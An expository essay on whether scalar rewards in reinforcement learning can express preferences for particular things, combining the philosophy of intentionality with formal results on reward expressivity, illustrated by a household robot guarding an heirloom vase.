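# Can a scalar reward represent a preference for a particular thing?

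## What is an object-directed preference, and what is a scalar reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical feedback. After an action, or at the end of a task, the system receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to collect more reward in future. Computer scientists call the reward scalar because it is a single number rather than a list of numbers or a description. People's preferences seem quite different because they concern things such as a friend, a house or a forest, and a person can usually say what such a preference is for. Whether a scalar reward can represent a preference of this kind is a question for both computer science and the philosophy of mind, where the discussion is much older.

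### Being about something

Thoughts, wishes and memories are about something, and philosophers call this property intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry defines it as the power of minds to represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs, and derives the word from the Latin *intendere*, meaning to be directed towards a goal or a thing. Intentionality in this sense does not require doing anything on purpose. A memory of a dead grandmother has it even if the memory comes unbidden, because the memory is about her.

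An object-directed preference is a preference whose content lies outside the head, in a thing or a state of affairs, rather than in a feeling or a score. The modern discussion of how mental states are directed at objects starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who revived the medieval term "intentional" in 1874. PhilPapers' *Brentano* page summarizes his thesis as the claim that all mental phenomena are intentional and nothing else is. He wrote of the "intentional inexistence" of an object, a phrase that Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, says analytic philosophers have much misunderstood. The prefix "in-" probably means "within", so the phrase says that the object exists in the mental act. Scholars still dispute whether Brentano took the object of a thought to be an item inside the mind, and whether he had changed his view by 1911, when he published clarifications.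 The dispute matters for preferences because if the object of a woman's wish to keep her vase were a picture in her head, she could fulfil the wish by looking after the picture.

An object-directed preference is about something, and it normally also has satisfaction conditions, meaning the way the world must be for the person to get what she wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting a mosquito to buzz off. The desire is directed at the mosquito and at the possibility of its leaving, and it is satisfied if the mosquito leaves. Beliefs have such conditions too, but they differ from desires in what philosophers call direction of fit. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* page, beliefs function to match the world, while desires function to make the world match them. If the mosquito is still there, someone who believes it has gone is mistaken, but someone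 who wants it gone is not.

On the standard view, a desire is satisfied if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not anyone feels anything about it. A man who wants a certain forest to survive gets what he wants if it survives, even if he has moved abroad and hears no more of it. If loggers clear the forest, his desire is not satisfied, even if his old neighbours keep sending him reassuring letters.

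The object of a preference may also not exist. People have looked for the fountain of youth. Grzankowski and Montague, in *Non-Propositional Intentionality*, list this among three peculiarities of the sentences that report such states. Another is that a person can stand in the attitude to a thing under one name and not under another, as a reader might fear Mark Twain without fearing Samuel Clemens. The last peculiarity concerns whether there is a particular thing that the person has in mind. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out in 1956 that "Mary wants a sloop" has two readings, which logicians can write as follows:

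∃x (x is a sloop and Mary wants x)

Mary wants that ∃x (x is a sloop and Mary has x)

The symbol ∃x means "there is some x such that". On the upper reading, Mary wants a particular sloop, perhaps one she saw in the harbour last week. On the lower reading, any sloop would do, and she wants, as Quine put it, to be relieved of slooplessness. A system that serves people's preferences would have to get this difference right, because someone who asks for "a vase" in a shop wants different help from someone who asks after "a vase" she left on the train.

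### Loving a thing and wanting something to be so

A mother loves her daughter and wants her to be well. Her love seems to be directed at a person, while her want is directed at a state of affairs, which may or may not hold. A sentence describing a state of affairs expresses what philosophers call a proposition. Propositionalists hold that all attitudes are ultimately attitudes to propositions, so that loving the daughter consists of beliefs, wants and hopes about her. According to Liefke (2023), this was long a working assumption in semantics and the philosophy of language, and it became a topic of debate only after 2000. Brentano went to the opposite extreme and took even belief to be an attitude to things, so that a person who thinks that there are ghosts simply believes in ghosts.

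In "Against Propositionalism" (2007), Michelle Montague argued that ordinary cases, such as Mary loving Nancy, contemplating the sky, or wanting Nancy's car, put the burden of proof on the propositionalist. She also argued that desires depend on a more basic attitude, liking, and that someone can like chocolate without thereby liking any state of affairs, such as having some. She did not directly attack the propositional view of desire.

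In *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional*, Grzankowski (2015) distinguished two forms of the claim that attitudes toward things reduce to attitudes toward propositions, and argued against both. On the strong form, every attitude toward a thing can be analysed in terms of attitudes toward propositions. Liking Sally is not the same as liking that she is nice, because Tom, a masochist, likes Sally but does not like that she is nice. Nor is liking a person the same as liking that the person has some property or other, because Barack Obama liked that Osama bin Laden was dead but did not like bin Laden. The weaker form requires no analysis, only that two people who share all their attitudes toward propositions also share all their attitudes toward things.

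Grzankowski argues against this weaker claim with a thought experiment based on a real experiment. In 1977 the biologist Smith took six young kiskadees (a reptile-eating bird) from their covered nests soon after their eyes had opened, and showed them painted wooden dowels. The birds gave alarm calls at dowels with the ring pattern of the venomous coral snake but not at the others, so their fear was apparently inborn. Grzankowski imagines Adam, whose ancestors evolved among deadly snakes, and Barry, whose ancestors did not. Neither has met a snake. They have had the same experiences and report the same beliefs and wishes. Yet Adam fears snakes and Barry does not, and Grzankowski can find no attitude to a proposition that explains the difference.

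*Advantages of Propositionalism* (Sinhababu 2015) gives the fullest defence of the reduction. It starts from the idea that we need attitudes to explain what people and animals do. Saying only that Rover the dog desires the meat and desires Lassie doesn't explain why he tries to eat the meat and mate with Lassie rather than the other way round. Similarly, Adam's fright would grow as a snake came closer, but it wouldn't depend on whether the snake had coiled itself into the shape of a letter. So Adam fears being near snakes, which is a state of affairs. Sinhababu admits that he has no formula for translating reports about things into reports about states of affairs. He can say only that to desire a thing is to desire that some state of affairs involving it obtain. He thinks love is most likely a rich collection of such attitudes, including the wish that the beloved be happy and that nothing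 destroy her.

In his reply, *Limits of Propositionalism*, Grzankowski (2016) accepts that desires may always be propositional if their role is to motivate people and to determine when they have got what they wanted. But he denies that loving, liking, fearing and hating always are, using Quine's example of the sloop. Someone can want a sloop but no sloop in particular, whereas it is nonsense to say that Jones loves a woman but no woman in particular. Sentences about states of affairs always seem to allow the looser reading. For example, Sally can love that a student brought her an apple without having any idea which student it was. So the proposed translations into sentences about states of affairs permit a reading that the originals exclude.

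Grzankowski concedes that a propositionalist can stop translating sentences and claim only that the facts about love rest on facts about wants and beliefs. He replies that explanations would then be circular. A man who keeps worrying that small, toothless dogs will harm him may explain that he has a fear of dogs, but this explains nothing if a fear of dogs is the fear that they will harm him. This is a better argument than the one from Adam and Barry, where the propositionalist can treat Adam's inborn disposition as itself a fear of being near snakes. But a standing fear can explain a passing one even when both concern harm, so the explanation may not be circular, and it remains open whether the facts about love rest on facts about wants and beliefs.

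Both sides agree, at least for the sake of argument, that someone who wants to protect a thing wants certain states of affairs in which the thing figures. This is the more useful result for the comparison with rewards, because states of affairs can be assigned numbers. An attitude like love is harder to place, because it has an object but nothing would count as its coming true. John Searle, who in 1983 explained all intentionality through conditions of satisfaction, has since made a similar exception for boredom. Grzankowski and Montague report that he now thinks a person can simply be bored by a friend, without the boredom being about any state of affairs.

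### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a family owns a vase that belonged to a great-grandmother, and engineers will train a household robot to protect it. The family would not accept an exact copy in its place. They have a preference for a particular, meaning one individual thing.

In reinforcement learning, the state is the condition of the house at a given moment, including where the vase, the robot and the cat are and whether the vase is whole. An observation is the information about the state that the robot receives, such as a camera image. An action is something the robot can do, such as rolling forward or lifting the vase. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions given what the robot has observed. The reward function assigns numbers, called rewards, to states, actions or histories.

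In the simplest formal model, the Markov decision process, the robot has access to the full state, and a Markov reward function depends only on the latest step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) contrasts this with more general models in which the agent has only a stream of observations. A real robot with a camera also has only observations.

A single reward does not settle which policy is best, because an action can pay off now and cost a great deal later. The usual yardstick is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

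G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4 give a return of 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916, or about 4.02. Neither the robot nor its engineers can be sure what an action will lead to, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

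Suppose the reward is 1 for each step at which an heirloom vase is whole and 0 for each step after it breaks, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If the vase never breaks, the return is 1/(1 − γ), or 100. If the robot leaves it on the hall table and the cat knocks it off after fifty steps, the return is about 39.5. The robot could instead carry the vase to a high shelf where it would be permanently safe, with a 10 per cent risk of dropping it immediately. The expected return is then 0.9 × 100, or 90, so moving the vase is the better policy. This result follows from the reward function and the facts about the house, without any specific instruction about shelves or cats.

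What does the number 1 mean in this calculation? Abel and Ho put the same question about a reward of 7, and their answer is that it means nothing alone. They draw on a classical result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that when preferences over uncertain outcomes obey certain axioms, a numerical scale can represent them, and that the scale is fixed only up to its unit and its zero point, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The vase robot behaves in the same way. If the engineers pay 70 per step where they had paid 1, the ranking of policies stays as it was. If they add 5 to every reward, every return rises by 5/(1 − γ), here 500, and again the ranking does not move. (This holds for a task that never ends. Where an episode can end early, a bonus for every step favours policies that keep it going.)

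Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and say their meaning is a preference ordering over policies, or ways of acting. This leaves a gap, because the family's preference is about a particular vase, not a way of acting. The vase appears only in the rule the engineers use to assign the numbers, not in the numbers themselves. This robot gets a 1 for an unbroken vase, and another robot gets the same 1 for a clean floor.

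In preference training, a language model's reward function is learned from comparisons rather than written by hand. People (or another model) compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a single score, so that the chosen outputs tend to score higher. This training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that turns differences in score into probabilities of being chosen. The language model then learns to produce outputs that score well. The score applies to the text, whatever the text is about.

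### Four questions about the vase

The engineers rewarded the robot for protecting the vase, but this doesn't by itself show that the robot wants to protect it. We would have to answer four questions before concluding that it does, and they can have different answers.

- **Can anyone write the family's preference as a reward function?** If the description of the state has an entry for the heirloom, the rule "1 if it is whole, 0 if not" goes some way. The family may also care about how things came about, for example that the vase has never left the house. A rule that looks only at the present state, with no record of the past in it, cannot register that. This is a question about what rules of a certain form can express, and no robot need exist for it to have an answer.

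- **Can the engineers compute the reward from what their instruments pick up?** Suppose that the cat breaks the vase while the robot is charging, and that an embarrassed cousin puts a good replica on the table. On paper the reward has fallen to 0. The camera delivers the same images as before, and a program that works from those images goes on paying 1.

- **Does training on the reward produce a robot that pursues the vase?** Assume that the engineers have solved the problem of the replica and that every reward is correct. Throughout training the heirloom stood on the hall table. A policy of guarding the heirloom and a policy of guarding whatever stands on the hall table would have collected exactly the same rewards, so the rewards alone give no reason to expect one and not the other. The difference comes out on the day the family moves the vase to a bedroom.

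- **Would the robot count as wanting the vase to be safe, or as valuing it?** Imagine that it follows the heirloom from room to room and ignores replicas. On action-based theories of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, to desire something is roughly to have a disposition to do what one believes will bring it about, and the robot may well qualify. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, set this motivational approach against a rival on which desires are positive evaluations. On the rival view, reliable guarding would not be enough. There are also philosophers who tie desire to learning from reward itself, and for them the robot's training history would matter as much as its conduct.

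A great-grandchild can value the vase although nobody has written a reward function for her. A programmer could build a robot that guards the vase by following a hand-written plan, with no reward or training. And even if a reward function captures the family's wishes perfectly, the robot it was meant for may learn to guard the hall table instead.

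## Which preferences can a scalar reward function express?

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. If he is right, some scalar reward function captures the family's wish to keep the great-grandmother's vase. But the hypothesis leaves open what a goal is and how much of the past a reward may depend on. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues made both points precise and proved that, for a Markov reward, the hypothesis is true of exactly those preferences that satisfy five axioms.

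### From preferences to numbers

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and ask when rewards can reproduce them. Since nobody can predict exactly what will happen in the house, the preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 90 per cent chance of one history and a 10 per cent chance of another. The notation A ≿ B means gamble A is at least as good as gamble B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. The gamble pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. One policy counts as better than another if, from some point onwards, it always leads to the better gamble over histories.

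Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The family can compare any two gambles, though it may find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The family's preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: for all A, B and C, and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. If the family would rather have the vase on the shelf than in the cupboard, it should still favour the shelf when a coin toss might send the vase to the bank in either case.
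- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Let A be a clean house with the vase intact, B a dusty house with the vase intact, and C a broken vase. There must be some chance of breakage at which the family finds the gamble on a clean house exactly as good as the dust.

If preferences satisfy these four axioms, there is a utility function u that gives every history a number, and the preferred of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. Conversely, ranking gambles by the expected value of any function from histories to numbers satisfies all four axioms.

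It is a short step from utility to reward. Write h·t for the history h followed by one more transition t, meaning one observation and the action taken on it. The reward for t can simply be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the empty history. Suppose the family cares that the vase has never left the house. The reward is then −10 the first time somebody carries it out and 0 on every later outing, because the harm is already done. So four axioms are enough for a scalar reward, provided that the reward may depend on the whole history. The drawback, as Bowling and colleagues point out, is that computing the reward requires remembering the whole history.

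### The fifth axiom

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Every transition t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and t·A means that t happens first and A follows. For all gambles A and B, and every t:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

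The formula is easier to read in terms of utility. Taking expected utilities on both sides and rearranging gives:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

If the same step comes before two different futures, it may shrink the difference in value between them, but it may not enlarge or reverse it. The step must shrink all such differences by the same factor. When γ(t) is 1, the axiom means that if a fair coin decides which of two histories will happen, the person does not mind which of them an extra step t would delay.

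The same equation also gives the reward. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Then u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so the utility of a history is the reward for its first step, u(t), plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this repeatedly gives the discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Under the axiom, the past cannot change which future is better. Suppose the robot also hands out the window seat on the daily school run, and the parents of Anna and Ben want them to take turns. If Anna has the window on the way there, it is better for Ben to have it on the way back, so "Ben on the way back" must have the higher utility regardless of who had the window earlier. But if Ben has the window on the way there, the same reasoning gives "Anna on the way back" the higher utility, which is a contradiction. The same problem arises with promises, debts,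 and much of a family's attachment to an heirloom, which depends on who owned it before.

### Taking turns at the window

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found this kind of failure by a different method in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to carry out a task. In the simplest version, Alice sorts all of Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses her task if the acceptable policies all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. They proved that for some tasks, no Markov reward function does this. The same is true if Alice instead ranks the policies, or sequences of states and actions.

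Their main example is an abstract version of the window seat. There are two states, the journey out and the journey back, and two actions, giving the window to Anna (1) or to Ben (2). V(1,2) is the expected return of giving it to Anna on the way out and to Ben on the way back. The parents accept the mixed policies (1,2) and (2,1) and reject the uniform policies (1,1) and (2,2).

The journeys alternate whoever sits at the window, so the robot's actions have no effect on how often it visits each state. Let m be the discounted number of visits to the journey out, and n the discounted number of visits to the journey back. For any actions a and b:

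V(a,b) = m R(out, a) + n R(back, b)

Now add the returns of the two mixed policies:

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = m [R(out, 1) + R(out, 2)] + n [R(back, 1) + R(back, 2)] = V(1,1) + V(2,2)

If both mixed policies had higher returns than both uniform ones, the left side would exceed the right. So no Markov reward on these two states can rank turn-taking above favouritism. This calculation assumes that the journeys alternate regardless of the policy, but Abel and colleagues state that no other transition probabilities or discount factor would make the ranking expressible.

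A milder failure follows from the same equation. Suppose Anna gets carsick, and the parents are equally happy with any policy that gives her the window at least once a day. If V(1,1), V(1,2) and V(2,1) are equal, V(2,2) must equal them too, so no reward can make only the fourth policy worse. A reward of 1 whenever Anna has the window does rank the first three above the fourth, but it also ranks (1,1) above the other two, a preference the parents don't have.

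A reward over histories can express the original task. The engineers can give a reward of 1 on each journey back if the window seat has changed hands since the journey out, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9 per journey, each mixed policy then has a return of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74, and each uniform policy has a return of 0. This reward depends on only one fact about the past, who had the window on the way out. If the engineers add that fact to the state, the reward becomes Markov again. Alice's problem was that the state omitted this fact, and a scalar reward can express turn-taking once the state includes it. In general, though, the state may need to record a great deal. With ten possible transitions, there are 10²⁰ different histories of twenty steps.

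Abel and colleagues tested how common tasks like this are. For each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any Markov reward could express each set. Under nearly all conditions, some sets could not be expressed, and the number rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, but the experiment shows that the window seat is not an isolated case. The check is quick. An algorithm writes the conditions that the returns must meet as linear inequalities, then either finds a reward function that meets them or determines that none exists.

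Abel and Ho later restated the theorem as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible task. The original proof shows only that some do. A world with a single state has no inexpressible task, because a reward there can favour any set of actions Alice likes.

### Different numbers, same preference

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ordering of policies, which Abel and Ho take to be the meaning of a reward function. Potential-based reward shaping, their second and less obvious example, also preserves this meaning.

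Suppose the robot has to carry the vase to a distant shelf. To speed up learning, the engineers pay a bonus for every step towards the shelf. If steps away from the shelf cost nothing, the robot can collect more by walking to and fro than by arriving. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The engineers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ they add the bonus

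F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 far from the shelf and 5 close to it. Moving closer earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The second bonus arrives a step later, so it is discounted by γ, and the round trip adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Over an endless task with bounded potentials, all the terms cancel except the first, and the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total changes by this same amount, so the ordering of policies doesn't change. Abel and Ho compare this to turning an active sentence into a passive one.

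If a reward function's meaning is just the ordering it gives to policies, a preference for a particular thing can have the same meaning as a preference for whatever is in its place. Suppose a family wants its heirloom vase guarded, and nobody can ever move the vase from the hall table. A reward for guarding the vase and a reward for guarding whatever stands on the table then give every policy the same return, although the family cares about the vase and not about the table. The two rewards differ in meaning only once the ordering covers houses where someone can move the vase. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking all possible histories before they consider any particular environment. But a suitable reward function is harder to find when it must work in many houses. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward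 function expressing it in all of them.

### Options that nobody can rank

The house is on fire, and the robot can save either the vase or a box of a grandfather's letters. The family may feel that neither is better. This is compatible with completeness if the two are equally good, but then adding a ten-euro note to the box would make it better than the vase. Many people would say that the note makes no difference, which means they do not rank the two at all. Numbers cannot represent this, because u(vase) must be greater than, less than or equal to u(letters).

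Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take this objection seriously in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They cite the economist Robert Aumann, who criticized completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of the person with the preferences. They also cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in this way, and so may a walk on the beach and breakfast. Anyone who writes a reward function has to treat such things as comparable. They conclude that researchers should know what they give up when they use a reward and should be open to other ways of describing goals.

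The robot has to save something, and a reward function at least makes it act. If the family has no ranking between the vase and the letters, it cannot complain about either choice. But the reward function also determines what the robot would sacrifice for one object and not for the other. If the utilities are equal, adding a ten-euro note to either object decides the choice every time. If they differ, the robot will take risks to save the object with the higher utility that it would not take for the other. The family has authorized neither behavior, so the reward function represents a preference that somebody had to invent.

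### Several objectives

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence, with all its abilities, serves to maximize reward. In one of their examples, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects may end up studying the tides, quarrying stone and founding a company. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021) that animals and people pursue several objectives at once, such as food, safety and companionship, and that an intelligent system should receive a separate reward for each.

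Silver and his co-authors wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". For example, an engineer can give safety a weight of 3 and cleanliness a weight of 1, then add the weighted scores. In 2015, Sutton had told some of his critics that there was no such thing as a multi-objective problem. Vamplew and colleagues accept that weighted sums are scalar, but object that no set of weights will select certain compromises.

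A small example shows that they are right. The robot has three ways of running the house for a week, with scores for safety and cleanliness:

| Plan | Safety | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the vase all day | 10 | 0 |
| Clean all day | 0 | 10 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 |

Suppose safety has weight w, between 0 and 1, and cleanliness has weight 1 − w. The first two plans then score 10w and 10(1 − w), so at least one of them scores 5 or more. The third plan always scores 4, so it never has the highest score. But a family that would accept neither a filthy house nor an unguarded vase would choose the third plan.

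This rules out weighted sums, but not scalar rewards. The engineers can wait until the end of the week and give the robot the lower of the two scores as its reward. The third plan then gets 4 and the others get 0. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, agree that such non-linear formulas are possible and list their drawbacks. The robot learns slowly because it gets no reward until the week is over, and it needs to keep running totals of both scores as part of its state. These are serious practical objections to learning from such a reward, but the reward still expresses the family's preference as a single number.

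Their last objection does concern what a scalar can express. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each week between guarding all day and cleaning all day. Safety and cleanliness then each average 5, so the lower average is 5, which beats the third plan. But one of the scores is 0 in every week, so the weekly reward is always 0, and a robot that receives only that reward can't be made to prefer the coin toss. Anyone who prefers it violates independence, because the family's formula rates guarding and cleaning equally, and a toss between two equally good options should be exactly as good as either. It is hard to see why a family should want good averages when one of its scores is 0 every week. A city with a thousand such robots, though, might well care about total accidents and total dirt.

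Limits on risk can break independence too. Suppose the family allows any plan with at most a 1 per cent chance of breaking the vase, and wants the cleanest house within that limit. Plan A gives a spotless house with a 2 per cent risk, and plan B a dusty house with no risk. The family prefers B, because A is over the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides between the plan the family chooses and plan C, which also gives a dusty house with no risk. If the family chooses A, the overall risk is only 1 per cent, which is allowed, and there is an even chance of getting the spotless plan, so the family now prefers A. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in problems where a system maximizes one reward subject to a limit on another, and conclude that such problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. The problems that don't fit are therefore not counterexamples to their theorem,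 but a family that limits risk still has a goal in the ordinary sense of the word.

A reward with several components can express more than a scalar reward can. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several components that characterizes it. Two components are enough for the window seat. One counts Anna's turns and the other counts Ben's, and the parents accept any policy that gives each child some turns.

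### Absolute priorities

Some people would say that the vase comes first, and that no amount of cleanliness could justify the slightest extra risk to it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, write this attitude as an axiom, Safety First. If o† is the disastrous outcome and p and q are any two gambles without it, then for every ε greater than 0:

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q

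Here ≺ means "is worse than". Such a preference violates continuity because, even when p is better than q, every mixture of p with disaster is worse than q, so no mixture is exactly as good as q.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility function, but its values are lists of numbers. These lists have a lexicographic order, which compares them like words in a dictionary, by the first entry, then by the second if the first entries are equal, and so on. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two entries are enough when there is one disastrous outcome. A safe outcome has the value (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary utility, and the disaster has the value (−1, 0). The expected value of the first entry is then minus the probability of disaster, so the plan less likely to end in disaster always ranks higher, and ordinary utility matters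 only when the probabilities are equal.

An engineer can't combine the two entries into one number if lower risk always takes priority over cleanliness. At each possible level of risk, plans range from dirty to clean, so each level would need its own interval on the number line, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more possible levels of risk than there are fractions, so the intervals can't all fit.

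An engineer might instead try a very large penalty for breaking the vase. Suppose one plan has a 0.1 per cent risk of breaking it and scores 10 for cleanliness, while another has a 0.09 per cent risk and scores 1. A penalty of 100,000 makes the robot choose the safer plan. If the risks differed by only a hundredth as much, the penalty would have to be about a hundred times as large, so no single penalty is large enough for every possible difference. But a particular house with a finite list of plans has a smallest difference in risk, so a sufficiently large penalty will work there. Shakerinava and colleagues grant that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

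They also show that with lexicographic rewards, as with scalar ones, a finite environment with suitable discounting always has a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting state. With limits on risk, the best policy may have to choose at random, and it may depend on where the robot starts.

Whether people have such absolute priorities is less clear. Almost any two plans differ slightly in risk, so cleanliness would hardly ever affect the robot's choice. It would not dust near the vase, and it might not let anyone into the room. People who call an heirloom priceless still carry it to another room to make space for a party. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon. Continuity therefore seems a lot to give up for a vase, though giving it up may be justified for larger disasters.

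The axioms restrict how preferences relate to one another, but not what they are about. Let u(h) be 1 if the great-grandmother's vase is whole at the end of history h, and 0 if it is not. Ranking options by the expected value of any function of histories satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so a scalar reward can express this preference. The reward can also be Markov if the state records enough of the past. It can depend on any fact in the history, but not on a fact the history leaves out, such as whether the vase on the table is the heirloom or a replica.

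## Can a reward stand for caring about one thing and not its copy?

If the state has separate entries for the heirloom (vase 1) and the replica (vase 2), a reward function can reward keeping vase 1 whole and give no reward for vase 2, even if the robot's camera can't tell them apart. But the family's attachment may involve more than keeping track of the right vase, and philosophers who study valuing disagree about whether any ranking of outcomes could capture that attachment.

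### Value that a perfect copy lacks

A perfect replica has the same shape, glaze and weight as the heirloom. G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, so an exact copy has the same intrinsic value. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish this from final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, and argue that final value can depend on a thing's relations to other things. Princess Diana's dress and Napoleon's hat are valuable because of who owned them, and a gun can be valuable because a soldier used it at Verdun.

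Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that the wish for a connection with Diana may explain why people came to value her dress, but that people don't value it merely as a means to that connection. They compare the dress to a wilderness that no human has touched, which would keep its value for us even if we could never go there.

The engineers could therefore tie the reward to the vase's history rather than to its entry in the state. To see the difference, suppose the great-grandmother owned a matching pair and a cousin has the other vase. If the cousins swap, a reward for having a whole vase that belonged to her stays the same, but a reward for vase 1 changes. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, discusses a similar case, in which someone loses one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another. He doesn't find it obvious that she has more to regret than if the dresses were merely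 useful. That seems right for a collector, but a family that has kept the same vase for sixty years might well mind the swap. Either way, a scalar reward can represent the family's preference once the family has decided what makes the vase the one it cares about.

### A hundred and one replicas

The rewards also determine how much the heirloom is worth compared with everything else. Suppose the family is slightly fond of replicas too, and the engineers set the reward at 1 per step for the heirloom and 0.01 per step for each whole replica. A potter offers to make as many replicas as the family likes, but he must grind up the original for the clay. A hundred replicas earn as much per step as the original, and 101 earn 1.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, accepting 101 replicas gives a return of 101 and refusing the offer gives 100, so the best policy is to hand over the heirloom.

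In general, if the original earns a and each copy earns ε, then n copies outweigh the original as soon as

nε > a, or n > a/ε

Lowering ε to 0.0001 only raises the number of replicas needed to 10,001. Although the reward for each vase is bounded, the total is unbounded because nothing limits the number of vases.

This problem comes from adding up the rewards, not from using a single number. The engineers could give no reward for replicas, or they could give 0.01 for the first, half as much for the next, and so on, which keeps the total below 0.02 however many replicas there are. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, warns against assuming that the goodness of a whole is the sum of the goodness of its parts, an assumption Moore had also rejected. Two things may each be better than a third but worse than it in combination, and a living room with a hundred identical vases might well be worse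 than a living room with one.

A ceiling on the utility of money can also represent a refusal to sell. Suppose the heirloom vase adds 1 to the utility of an outcome, while money, replicas and parties together add at most 0.5. Then no price makes up for the certain loss of the vase. The robot will still carry the vase upstairs before a party, because a 1 per cent chance of dropping it lowers expected utility by only 0.01, and the party may add 0.1. If a child's safety adds 1,000, the robot will drop the vase to catch the child. So a family can turn down every offer for its vase without the lexicographic priorities that violate continuity. A scalar reward can represent both how strongly the family cares about the vase and what it would give up for it.

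### Keeping what one has

People who are attached to a thing are often reluctant to exchange it, even for something better. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He distinguished valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Cohen described someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He objected that this person treated the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". He also noted that people can promise to value a thing until something better comes along, but can't in the same way promise to cherish it until then.

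A reward function can include a bias toward keeping an existing thing. If the old statue is worth 10, the new one is worth 11, and the engineers subtract 3 for destroying a statue, then keeping the old statue gives 10 and replacing it gives 8, so the robot keeps it. If the new statue were worth 14, replacing the old one would give 11, so the robot would replace it. In Cohen's view, too, the bias is not absolute, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains his essay.

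A special penalty may be unnecessary. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of final value. An old statue then has something that its replacement lacks. This explanation works well for heirlooms but less well for a statue that an unknown sculptor finished last week. Cohen would still have us keep that statue, though it has hardly any history.

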